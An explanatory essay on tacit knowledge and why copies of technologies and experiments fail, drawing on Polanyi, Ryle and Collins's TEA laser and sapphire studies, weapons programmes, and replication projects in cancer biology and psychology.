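# Tacit knowledge and failed replication in the transfer of scientific and weapons know-how

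## What tacit knowledge is and how to tell it from a secret

Tacit knowledge is skill or understanding that its holders have not put into words, symbols or drawings, and perhaps could not. It usually passes from one person to another through contact and practice. Explicit knowledge is recorded in texts, equations, drawings and computer files, and a stranger can copy it without meeting the author. The difference matters when people try to reproduce a laser, a delicate measurement, an atomic bomb or a jet engine in a new place. Some of these attempts have failed or taken years, even though the copiers had good documents or a working example. Sociologists of science often attribute such failures to tacit knowledge that the copiers lacked. This explanation is plausible but easy to overuse, because copies fail for other reasons too. Trained AI models raise the question in a new form, because a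 model can do skilled work and yet is a file that anyone with access can copy exactly.

### Knowing how and telling how

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) points out that almost any description of an acquaintance fits millions of other people, yet we can pick out the acquaintance's face at a glance. The British police of his day had witnesses assemble a suspect's likeness from a file of 550 facial features, and the result served only as one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a man named Gold, whom they suspected of being his accomplice, Fuchs hesitated. He recognised Gold only when he saw a film of him walking.

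Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. We rely on the features of a face while attending to the whole, and we cannot rely on a feature and inspect it at the same moment. A batsman who looks at his bat, for example, spoils his stroke. Polanyi accepted that study can reveal some of these hidden details. Motion studies, for instance, identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill. But a learner who has practised every part must still discover the knack of combining them, which the teacher was unable to put into words.

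Gilbert Ryle (1945), an Oxford philosopher, distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, and argued that nobody can define the second in terms of the first. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises and can recite them all but still plays badly, because he cannot see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others would not help, because he would have to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end.

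Polanyi and Ryle describe different obstacles. Polanyi's expert cannot produce the instructions. Ryle thought that someone could always explain, at least in principle, why a skilled person tends to succeed, but that a listener might have the whole explanation and still lack the skill. Philosophers still argue over whether knowing how and knowing that are two types of knowledge, though the answer makes little difference to the history of copied lasers and bombs. Snowdon raises doubts about the distinction in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that much of the recent debate misreads Ryle.

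The working definitions for this history come from MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists who interviewed nuclear weapons designers. Their chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* defines explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can formulate in words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and transfer by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has formulated completely in this way, and that perhaps nobody can, so impersonal means alone cannot store or transfer all of it. An earlier version of the chapter, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), described it more briefly as knowledge "embodied in people". As a result, unlike a widely held text, which outlives its author, a skill that nobody practises decays and can disappear with the last people who had it.

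### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The definition does not distinguish between knowledge that nobody has spelled out and knowledge that nobody can spell out, which causes most of the confusion about tacit knowledge. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University whose first published paper followed scientists learning to build the then-new TEA laser, tried to clear up this confusion. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) asked what stops people from spelling out a piece of knowledge, and he named a kind of tacit knowledge after each of his three answers.

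Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could tell one another but happen not to. An expert may leave out a step because he assumes the learner knows it, and the learner does not know to ask. Or the expert may have stumbled on the right method without noticing that it mattered. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how engineers in Iran's uranium enrichment programme had the materials and plenty of information for building centrifuges, yet many of their machines went out of balance and disintegrated. Technicians had assembled the parts without fabric gloves, leaving traces of sweat and skin that were enough to wreck a machine spinning at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute. Carrigan presents this as a case of missing tacit knowledge. In Collins's scheme it is relational, because once somebody has noticed the problem, anyone can state the remedy in one line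 of a manual.

For somatic tacit knowledge, which lies in the body's skill, Collins's example is balancing on a bicycle. Here a rule does exist, and Polanyi himself wrote it down. A rider who begins to tip over must steer into a curve on the side of the fall, with a radius that obeys

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}$$

where *v* is the speed and *α* the angle of imbalance. At twice the speed, the same tilt calls for a curve of four times the radius. Nobody learns to ride from this formula, because human brains and reactions are too slow to use it. Collins suggests that on a small asteroid with almost no gravity a rider would topple so gently that there would be time to look up each correction in a booklet, as one does when assembling flat-pack furniture. A machine with fast enough feedback can apply such rules on Earth. So somatic knowledge can in principle go into writing, although the writing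 may be useless to a human learner.

Collective tacit knowledge comes only from living in a community. The same cyclist, once able to balance, has to ride through traffic, which requires knowing how to catch a driver's eye at a junction and how the driver will interpret the glance. These conventions differ between Amsterdam and Beijing, and they change. Collins argued that no written description captures them, because it records them at one moment and the reader still needs social judgement to use it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he wrote that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not the collective kind "as far as we can foresee". He added that this was not a prophecy. In 2010 he could not imagine how anyone would build a machine that kept in touch with a changing society. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024)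 granted that neural networks had brought startling improvements in handling language and had the potential to keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet.

All three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person learning, so learners who sense that they have picked up something unspoken cannot tell from that feeling which kind it was. Although anyone could write down any single item of relational knowledge, nobody could write down all of it at once, because that would require a complete list of what the other person does not know.

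### Secrets

Collins counts deliberately kept secrets as relational tacit knowledge, at least when nobody has written them down, because people acquire them in the same way as other tacit knowledge, by getting close to the person who has them. He admits that the category is a ragbag. He quotes an account of Japanese folk potteries in which apprentices are expected to "steal" the master's secrets by watching, and a master who is asked a question asks why the apprentice was not looking.

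When explaining a failed copy, though, it is better to treat secrecy separately, because it has a different remedy. A classified blueprint is explicit knowledge, and a spy who photographs it gets everything it contains. An unwritten trick that its owner won't mention is a less clear case, but the owner could still explain it in a sentence. One test is to imagine that the holder willingly opens the files and answers every question. If the copier could then succeed from the answers alone, secrecy was the obstacle; otherwise, something else was missing. The test needs care because, as the Iranian gloves show, a willing informant might not think to mention a precaution even if nobody was hiding it.

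### Other reasons why a copy fails

"Tacit knowledge" refers to what nobody has written down, but it can easily become a label for whatever remains unexplained. Economists have long complained about this. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offered what they called a sceptical economist's guide to the term. *More on Tacit Knowledge* (2007), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets, reproduces the abstract of a paper which objects that economists take tacit knowledge "virtually as a fact" when they should treat it as a hypothesis to clarify and test. The complaint is fair, and answering it requires close examination of the rival explanations in each case.

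Some of the rival explanations are mundane. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* begins with an admittedly incomplete list of what a country needs for a nuclear weapon besides the will to have one. The list includes enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, and institutions able to build and manage a large construction project. A programme without fissile material will not produce a bomb, however skilled its designers. Neither will one whose managers cannot get its departments to work together, and outsiders can easily mistake poor management for a lack of skill.

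A country may also fail to copy a technology because it lacks the necessary industrial base. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli argue that military technology has become so complex that it is harder to imitate now than a century ago, even if globalisation and the internet have helped information spread. In The Washington Post, they write that a country can use stolen designs only after it has built an advanced industrial, scientific and technological base. This explanation overlaps with tacit knowledge because an industrial base includes experienced people, but it also includes machine tools, suppliers and test facilities, which a visiting expert cannot bring.

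Finally, the original result may have been wrong. This is seldom a concern with a device that visibly works, but it is a serious one with a laboratory finding. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, point out that in novel research scientists can choose between conflicting results only by judging who is competent. If a second laboratory fails to reproduce a published result, its staff may lack the tacit skill or the effect may not exist, and the failure alone does not show which.

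A long delay in replication does not distinguish tacit knowledge from a secret either. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals that Western laboratories did not repeat until 1999, about 20 years after the original. He attributed "at least some" of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. But Western physicists had also doubted the Russian figures, and they could not rule out that Moscow had special crystals developed for military purposes, a suspicion the Russians apparently did nothing to dispel. The length of a delay reflects all its causes combined, including any periods when laboratories put little effort into the replication.

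The evidence for tacit knowledge is stronger when copiers fail even though they have the documents, materials and money, and their informants answer freely. They then succeed without receiving any new document, after working beside someone who can already do it or after long practice of their own. Even this is not conclusive, because a visiting expert may bring a sample or a special tool as well as a skill.

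### Documents, objects and people

Written accounts, objects and people can all transfer know-how, but each transfers only part of it. A written account includes only what its author knew to be important and had room for. An object can convey more than its maker could describe, because the recipient can measure it, handle it and take it apart. But it shows the result of manufacture much better than the procedure. A finished centrifuge, for example, doesn't show that its assemblers wore gloves.

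People bring habits they have never noticed, a sense of how hard the job is, and a reason to believe it can be done. Collins found that the last two affect how long others keep trying. Governments with nuclear ambitions appear to have understood the value of people. According to Carrigan, successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work, but in their early years they regularly sent their own scientists abroad to train and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

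Four questions let us compare cases as different as a laser and a warhead: what the recipients received (a document, an object, a person's help or some mixture), what they still lacked, how they acquired it, and how long that took. In the Iranian case, the recipients had materials and information but lacked one precaution, which they found by trial and error. Carrigan says they lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work, although the story comes from a television interview with the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Other recipients have acquired the missing skill by bringing in a practitioner, or have bought a machine with the skill already built in, which is known as black-boxing.

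The most recent cases concern trained AI models. Such a model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, often billions. During training, a computer repeatedly changes these values until the program does better on a huge collection of examples. The final values, called weights, determine what the model does and are stored in an ordinary file. The model's outputs are the text or code it produces in use, or the probabilities behind them. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can gain some of the teacher's abilities this way without anyone copying the teacher's weights.

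## The TEA laser, which no laboratory in the study built from papers alone

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. It soon became known as the TEA laser, short for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". By the summer of 1971 at least seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins, then a master's student in sociology at the University of Essex, went round asking their scientists how they had learned to build it.

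In a gas laser, an electric current raises gas molecules to an excited state, and light bouncing between two mirrors makes them release that energy as more light of the same wavelength. At higher pressure the same volume holds more molecules and can deliver more power, so in the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to raise the pressure. But the laser needs a uniform discharge to excite the gas everywhere, and above a few torr (an atmosphere is 760 torr) electricity tends to jump across in an arc, a narrow channel that leaves most of the gas unexcited. When the Canadians announced their laser, nobody else had got much past half an atmosphere.

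They solved the problem by sending the current in pulses too short for an arc to build up. They also sent it across the laser instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. Their first version was the "pin-bar" laser, named after the shape of its electrodes. In the later "double discharge" version, a preliminary discharge ionised the gas and triggered the main pulse.

Cost and size do not explain the failures. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, put the cost at between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and for equipment such as oscilloscopes that any laser laboratory would already have. Several of the lasers could stand in one room. Someone who had built a pin-bar laser before could build another in a few days, while a double discharge laser might take several weeks because of the machining. There was also no room for argument about whether a copy worked. Collins recalled in Physics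 Today's *Q&A* (2021) that a working TEA laser produced an infrared beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke.

### How the laboratories learned

Collins found the seven British laboratories by asking at each one for the names of others. Two were government-run, including a defence laboratory he called "Grimbledon", and five were university departments. He interviewed their scientists in some depth and toured the laboratories. Later he did the same at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain, including the Canadian one where it began, which he called "Origin".

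Most of the British scientists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A fuller article followed in *Applied Physics Letters* that June, and by the time Collins published there was a considerable literature. But nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Collins concluded that scientists could at best learn from the literature what others had done and who had done it.

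The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser. Collins diagrammed the main transfers of information as twelve links. Four involved a long stay by a visiting fellow, a student or someone who worked at the source laboratory for a time. The rest depended on visits and telephone calls. The number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. Many attempts failed after the first visit, and the builders had to go back or telephone again.

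Personal connections largely determined who could learn from whom. Six of the twelve links grew out of earlier exchanges about other lasers or electronics. One North American link arose because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the source laboratory. Only one link began with an unsolicited letter, and it looked fragile until the laboratory started sending students to the source. This reliance on personal contact put heavy demands on the few people who could help. One of the inventors calculated that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and said that the demand for his appearances had stopped his development work for a full year.

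In a later interview, *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), Collins called this "a very clean result". He said that everyone with a working laser had spent time with people who had one, and that those whose lasers would not work had not. The findings in the 1974 paper are messier, because it counts telephone calls as well as visits and describes builders who had visited a successful laboratory and still failed. In the original data, contact with a successful builder looks necessary but certainly not sufficient.

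A British group that entered the field too late to be included in the sample built what seemed to its members an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere. It did not work, they could not explain why, and they gave up. Unreliable equipment, and not only a lack of tacit knowledge, may explain the failure. Another of Collins's informants said that laboratories did not normally demonstrate their big lasers because these worked perhaps one day in five, and nobody could predict which day. The group may have built a sound copy and been unable to tell it from a faulty one.

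### The capacitor lead

Collins's favourite example of what the papers left out concerns a piece of wire. A TEA laser stores charge in a capacitor and then releases it through the gas. Any wire in that circuit has inductance, which opposes changes in the current. If the voltage across the inductance is *V* and the inductance is *L*, the current can grow only at the rate *V*/*L*. In the simplest version of the circuit, with capacitance *C* and no resistance, the current reaches its peak after a time

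$$t = \frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{LC}$$

Doubling the inductance therefore delays the peak by about 40 per cent. A longer lead has more inductance, and too much delay can let an arc form before the laser finishes its pulse.

A circuit diagram shows that the capacitor is connected to the top electrode, but not how long the lead between them should be. Collins told Physics Today that someone working from the diagram would naturally put the capacitor, which is big and heavy, on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long, and the result would look like a laser but not lase. Someone who had been to a laboratory with a working laser would instead build a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, and could copy the frame without knowing what it was for.

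A scientist at Origin told Collins that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought quite insignificant. He said he could see this only because of his previous experience. Staff at the other laboratory could not have put the point in a paper at that stage, however willing they were to share what they knew, because they did not know it.

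Once someone has noticed the problem, however, the instruction to keep the lead short is easy to write down. In Collins's later terms, this is relational tacit knowledge, much like the Iranian technicians' missing gloves. Keeping the lead short takes no special dexterity, and a captioned photograph might have been enough to explain it.

### The electrodes

The electrodes of one double discharge model raise a different problem, because here the builders had an exact specification. Their source gave them a set of equations for what engineers call a Rogowski profile. This is a shape that is flat in the middle and curves away towards the edges, so that the electric field is nowhere stronger than in the centre of the gap. A strong field at an edge would invite an arc. In a common form, for two electrodes a distance *d* apart, the curve of the upper one is

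$$y = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{d}{\pi}\,e^{\pi x/d}$$

where *y* is the height above the midline and *x* is the distance outwards. Far inside the gap the exponential term vanishes and the surface is flat.

An equation like this specifies the ideal shape but not how closely a real piece of metal has to follow it. The source laboratory had also given the impression that the tolerances had to be small. One laboratory took this seriously and found the machining impossible. Another British laboratory had made the shapes roughly, with templates and a file, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins reports that both succeeded completely.

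The unsuccessful laboratory was working with more precision than the laser needed. Its staff lacked that information, which is hardly a skill, and staff at another British laboratory could have given it to them in one telephone call. Collins estimated that working with others could have saved the laboratory perhaps six months and £2,000. That sum was the full cost of the most expensive TEA laser.

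That call was unlikely, because the British laboratories other than Grimbledon hardly co-operated. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven, eight had not heard of each other's work on the laser. But ignorance was not the main reason. When laboratories learned of the others from Collins, they arranged no new contacts. He later deliberately told staff at one laboratory about useful progress at another, and they still did not try to get in touch.

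### People who had not built one

Every laboratory that passed on the skill had a working laser of its own. Two of Collins's respondents described trying to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a TEA laser, and both attempts failed. Collins concluded that a middleman could not pass on the skill without having practised it.

Collins and R. G. Harrison examined the unpredictability of the process in *Building a TEA Laser: The Caprices of Communication* in 1975. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins restated the finding about intermediaries more strongly, saying that no scientist succeeded where the informant was a middleman who had not built a device himself. Even a successful builder who seemed to be sharing information freely was unlikely to pass on the skill without extended contact, and sometimes the learner failed anyway. Learners also couldn't tell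 whether they had acquired the skill until they tried to build a laser.

The finding about intermediaries is harder to explain by secrecy than the others, since an intermediary who passes on all the details is hiding nothing. A likely reason for the failures is that an intermediary can repeat instructions but cannot identify the fault when the laser does not work. However, the 1974 paper mentions only two such attempts and does not report how complete the details were or how long the learners persisted.

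### What the authors left out on purpose

The papers were inadequate guides to building the laser partly because their authors did not intend them as guides. Collins had no doubt that scientists wrote at least the early articles almost entirely to claim priority. Some respondents thought that these articles would have misled a builder more than they helped. A scientist at Origin said that a published article always contains enough to show that its authors have done something, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". If others could do it, he said, they would know as much as the authors. In 2021 Collins remembered the journals as containing very good information about how to build the laser, but his 1974 account, written closer to the events, is much less favorable to them.

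Visitors met the same reluctance. Nobody reported an outright refusal, and nearly every laboratory told Collins that it was open to anyone, but some showed visitors only part of the apparatus. Others answered questions but volunteered nothing, which was an effective way to withhold information because visitors could not ask about details they did not know were important. One scientist told Collins that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins found no sign of military or commercial secrecy about the laser's design in Britain. The scientists were competing for results and grants, and small laboratories feared that larger ones would take their ideas and get ahead. Grimbledon could be generous because it was already well ahead.

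So some of what looks like tacit knowledge in the study was information that people kept to themselves. This weakens the claim that the skill could not be conveyed in writing, because nobody had yet seriously tried to write it all down. But concealment does not explain everything. The builders at the source laboratories did not fully understand their own lasers, and one developer told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how his worked. Even when a laboratory hid nothing, visitors who examined its laser closely could miss something crucial.

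Collins called this unrecognised knowledge in his sapphire study, and noted that once somebody recognises it, scientists can pass it on without personal contact. That fits the transformer well, and probably the capacitor lead too.

Visits may also have helped by convincing builders that the laser could work. A physicist told Collins that getting a helium-neon laser started takes so much patience that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it did. One TEA laser builder said a design had impressed him because he had seen it working. Comparing people who made visits with people who did not cannot separate the effect of this encouragement from the effect of skills learned during the visits.

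### Whether the study could have missed a solitary builder

Asking each laboratory for the names of others could miss anyone who had worked from papers alone, since that person was likely to have spoken to nobody and so would not be named. To look for such builders, Collins sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through grant applications to the Science Research Council, and searched for articles citing the original papers. None of these checks turned up an unknown builder.

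But the checks were not very sensitive. They found three, four and one of the laboratories respectively, all of which he already knew about. Suppose that a solitary builder was as easy to find as these seven laboratories and that the three checks were independent of each other. The chance of escaping all of them would then be

$$\frac{4}{7}\times\frac{3}{7}\times\frac{6}{7}\approx 0.21$$

or about one in five. The assumptions are crude, and a university physicist would have been easier to catch than someone in a company. Nothing suggests that such a person existed, but the study gives only moderate assurance that there was none.

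Collins wrote that he could not categorically rule out a laboratory ever building the laser from published sources, since someone might reinvent it without reading anything. Grimbledon and a French laboratory had nearly done something similar. They were no more than six months behind Origin in building a double discharge laser, although the simpler pin-bar design had apparently not occurred to them. Collins also thought the laser was probably an unusually good case for his argument, because it was so new that scientists could not have learned the relevant skills during their training.

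Collins did not set out to test a theory of tacit knowledge. He told Fetz and Collins|Fetz that he had never heard of the term when he wrote the study. He thought of the scientists as learning something like a language, and he adopted Polanyi's term after a referee, Michael Mulkay, suggested that the paper was about tacit knowledge.

### Later builders and full instructions

Later builders should have had an easier time if the missing knowledge was mostly the kind that people can write down once they notice it, and there are some signs that they did. In 1974 P. N. D. Maggs, who had just completed a three-year research studentship, began building a TEA laser at Essex that was meant to be stable enough for practical work. The recollection that accompanies his *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system* describes an attempt to combine all the current knowledge and experience of TEA laser design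 in one machine. It was to fire 100 times a second, when many systems managed only one or two. The problems listed for TEA lasers at the time were variation between pulses, radio noise and the slow firing rate, and the list doesn't include difficulty in getting a laser to lase at all. Maggs's machine worked, but he built it among laser physicists, so his success doesn't show whether written instructions would have been enough.

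Amateurs are a better place to look, because many of them have no laboratory to visit. Sam's Laser FAQ, a long online guide for hobbyists compiled by Samuel Goldwasser, gives complete descriptions, with diagrams, of home-built lasers from *Scientific American* and other sources. Goldwasser's *Photos of Home-Built Nitrogen Lasers* shows a TEA laser that Jarrod Kinsey built at home. It uses nitrogen instead of carbon dioxide, so it is related to the lasers Collins studied but is not a copy of them. The carbon dioxide lasers that amateurs usually build run at low pressure, where the discharge is much easier to control. The photographs show that a home workshop can produce a laser of the TEA type, but they don't show how Kinsey learned to build it, and a hobbyist who gets stuck can write to another one.

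Laboratories could also buy the laser from two Canadian firms, which manufactured it under licence with engineers' drawings and continuing advice from the laboratories that had developed it. When Collins wrote, the firms had sold one to a British laboratory that had tried and failed to build its own. The purchase gave the laboratory a working laser, but nobody there had learned how to build one.

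The nearest thing to a proper test appears in a footnote to Collins. A new article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* gave unusually full instructions for a double discharge laser, including scale drawings, coordinates for the electrodes, directions for making a special machining tool and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory decided to build from it. Collins published before the outcome was known, but he recorded how the attempt began. The scientists first telephoned the authors to make certain that the tolerances given in the article were correct. After the call, they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to have an outside contractor machine them.

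## Repeating an experiment: sapphire, cancer biology and psychology

A group at Moscow State University, led by Vladimir Braginsky, reported that sapphire crystals kept vibrating for far longer than anyone in the West could make them. The group's figures were hard to judge for about 20 years. The builders of a TEA laser could tell that it worked because its beam could make a wall smoke, but a measurement has no such sign of success.

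### How long sapphire rings

The quality factor, or Q, of an object measures how slowly its vibrations die away. A bell with a high Q rings for a long time. If an object vibrates at frequency *f*, the size of the vibration after a time *t* is

$$A(t) = A_0\,e^{-\pi f t/Q}$$

so it halves after about 0.22 *Q*/*f* seconds. The Russians reported Qs of up to 400 million at room temperature. The small crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second, which means that the vibration would take about 37 minutes to halve. Nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million, which corresponds to less than five minutes. Collins mentions ringing times of tens of years, but he seems to have read Q as a number of seconds.

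The figure mattered to physicists who were designing detectors for gravitational waves, because mirrors with a higher Q add less noise to the signal. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow all tried to repeat the Russian measurements. The experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field and follows the vibration with a laser. Energy also escapes through the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air. These losses add up:

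$$\frac{1}{Q_{\text{measured}}} = \frac{1}{Q_{\text{crystal}}} + \frac{1}{Q_{\text{apparatus}}}$$

A clumsy experimenter will therefore get too low a figure. Too high a figure is much less likely, because hardly anything could accidentally feed energy into the crystal at exactly the right frequency. If the Russian figure was correct and the Western crystals were just as good, about seven-eighths of the energy lost in the best Western experiments went into the apparatus.

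### What the Glasgow group learned

In the summer of 1998, after a series of failures, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. A Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire that was supposed to have one. The Glasgow group tried 20 different suspensions over three weeks but never got a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said.

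The Glasgow scientists believed him, though an outsider might have taken this for an excuse. They had watched him work. When he adjusted the apparatus, the readings improved, and when he warned that a change would make them worse, it did. This was some evidence of his skill, and they could observe it without knowing the true Q of sapphire.

Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. He and the group spent 90 hours in the laboratory over a week and measured a Q of more than 100 million, at least double the previous Western best. They got a similar result with sapphire grown in America, which made it unlikely that the Russians' figures depended on special crystals. A Glasgow scientist who had worked alongside Checkhov later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

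Many of Checkhov's methods were simple. The Glasgow group had been pumping out the chamber for about two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov pumped for half as long and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. He used a very short thread because short threads have fewer natural frequencies, and a thread drains energy from the crystal if one of these is close to the crystal's own. He replaced Glasgow's steel piano wire with fine Chinese silk. The silk had to be greasy, so he greased it with lard or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow scientists found that some people's skin grease worked better than others', and began recording in their notebooks whose grease was on each thread.

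The group's leader said that they had learned patience most of all. Before, if several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they would have been tempted to accept it. Checkhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed such a figure.

Some of this was already in a book by Braginsky and two colleagues, which recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal, and included a diagram with a short thread. But readers could easily take the diagram as schematic, like the circuit diagram of the TEA laser, and there are no standard terms for the right amount of grease.

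Collins used the case to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that a visit can pass on and a paper may not:

- **Concealed knowledge** is what experimenters keep to themselves or journals have no room to print.
- **Mismatched salience** means that two groups pay attention to different variables, so one doesn't think to mention what the other doesn't think to ask.
- **Ostensive knowledge** is what someone has to point to, demonstrate or let the learner feel, such as how much grease is enough.
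- **Unrecognised knowledge** is a habit that matters although neither the experimenter nor a visitor who picks it up realises it.
- **Uncognised or uncognisable knowledge** covers abilities such as forming a sentence in one's native language, which people exercise without knowing how and learn only by unconscious imitation.

He thought the short thread and the poorer vacuum were concealed knowledge, mismatched salience or both. The choice of thread and the greasing combined mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognised knowledge. He found no sign that the fifth kind had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because the two groups already shared the same broad scientific language. The other four largely correspond to what he later called relational tacit knowledge.

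Checkhov's visits clearly helped, but he brought thread and crystals as well as skill, and his visits gave the Glasgow group the confidence to continue. A visit from Moscow was not strictly necessary, since an Australian group briefly mentioned in July 1999 that it had repeated the result independently, using tungsten wire. Collins also proposed an easy way to improve written reports. Authors could state how many months and attempts their first success took, and how many attempts they still need now that they are practised. Others trying to repeat the work would then know how long to persist before doubting the result.

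### The experimenter's regress

With sapphire, the direction of likely errors gave physicists some help in judging who was right. Without such help, scientists can get caught in what Collins calls the experimenter's regress. Suppose one laboratory reports a new effect and another fails to find it. The usual way to check whether the second laboratory did the experiment properly is to see whether it got the right result. But the right result depends on whether the effect exists, and scientists need a properly done experiment to find that out. A third laboratory doesn't settle the matter, because the same question arises about its competence.

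Scientists therefore end up judging one another's competence. According to Collins and Evans, once scientists agree, they have settled at the same time which theory is correct, which experiments are reliable and which experimenters are skilled. *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology* quotes the psychologist Paul Meehl's less flattering account of his own field, in which theories produce years of ambiguous results until experimenters lose interest.

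The regress is a real difficulty, but less severe when experimenters can check their skill in another way. They can try their apparatus on something whose behaviour is known, or confirm that an intermediate step has worked. They can also ask whether incompetence could have produced the result. A badly hung crystal gives a low Q, so incompetence is a poor explanation for a high one, although Collins noted that cheating would have been easy.

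### Cancer papers as instructions

Between 2013 and 2020, researchers in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) reported in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that they could not design a complete protocol for any of the experiments from the published paper alone. They needed only a few clarifications for 17 experiments and a moderate amount or more for 99.

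They therefore wrote to the original authors, who were extremely or very helpful for 79 experiments (41 per cent), moderately or somewhat helpful for 36, and minimally helpful for 17. For the remaining 61, almost a third, the authors gave no help or did not reply. Some questioned the value of replication and declined to help. One request for details was answered with "a standard procedure was used". The amount of work explains little of the difference in helpfulness, since authors who received longer lists of questions were only slightly less helpful.

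The missing details included catalogue numbers for reagents, how densely the cells were growing, and how many cells to inject into each mouse. Someone in the original laboratory could have written each of these down in a line. So the figure of zero out of 193 measures poor reporting and doesn't show that cancer biology depends on skills that nobody can put into words.

The next stage of the project is more informative about skill. The team had its protocols peer reviewed, and the journal invited original authors to take part in each review. Even so, 51 of the 76 experiments the team started needed further changes, and it could make those changes in full in only 21 of the 51. In one experiment the mice developed cancer, but the light-producing cells meant to show its progress gave no detectable signal. The team solved this by selecting brighter cells and running a pilot study to find a better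 timetable.

In another experiment, at least 80 per cent of a batch of tumour cells had to carry a working copy of an added gene before the cells went into mice. The team never reached that level, despite new cells and suggestions from the original authors, and eventually gave up. The threshold was a check on technique that did not depend on the disputed result, so failing to reach it was not evidence against the original claim. The failure also did not prove that the team lacked a skill, since the cells may never have behaved as the original paper described.

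Errington and colleagues completed 50 of the 193 experiments, but the other 143 were not failed replications. The team abandoned many because of cost or delay. In one case the original authors agreed to share a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but the institutions had not finished the paperwork after more than a year, so the team remade it. The completed experiments tested 158 effects, according to *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, and often gave weaker evidence than the originals or contradicted them. By then the team had asked for advice and had expert review, so a missing catalogue number probably doesn't explain these results, though a missing laboratory skill might.

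### Expert advice in psychology

Psychologists have tested whether a failed replication succeeds when the replicators get better advice. In 2015 the Reproducibility Project: Psychology reported that only 36 of 97 published findings had replicated. In 11 of its studies, the replicators did not fully address concerns that the original authors had raised in advance, and only one of those 11 succeeded. Critics led by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that flawed designs probably explained the failures.

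*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur et al., 2020) repeated 10 of the 11 studies in two versions. One used the 2015 protocol. For the other, the researchers revised the protocol to address the original authors' concerns and had experts review it before collecting data. One revised version tested undergraduates at elite universities instead of online workers, and another used pictures of frogs instead of caterpillars for comparison. Altogether, 13,955 people took part at 59 sites.

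The effect sizes below are correlations (*r*), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A statistically significant result is one that would be unlikely if there were no effect.

| Version of the ten studies | Median number of participants | Statistically significant results | Median effect size (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original studies | 76 | 10 | .37 |
| 2015 replications | 85.5 | 1 | .11 |
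| 2020, with the 2015 protocol | 562.5 | 0 | .04 |
| 2020, with the expert-reviewed protocol | 629.5 | 2 | .05 |

On average, expert review raised the effect size by .002 or .014, depending on the method of analysis, and neither increase was distinguishable from zero. The two significant effects under the revised protocols were a quarter to a third the size of the originals. One of them was clearly larger than under the 2015 protocol, but with ten comparisons this could easily be chance.

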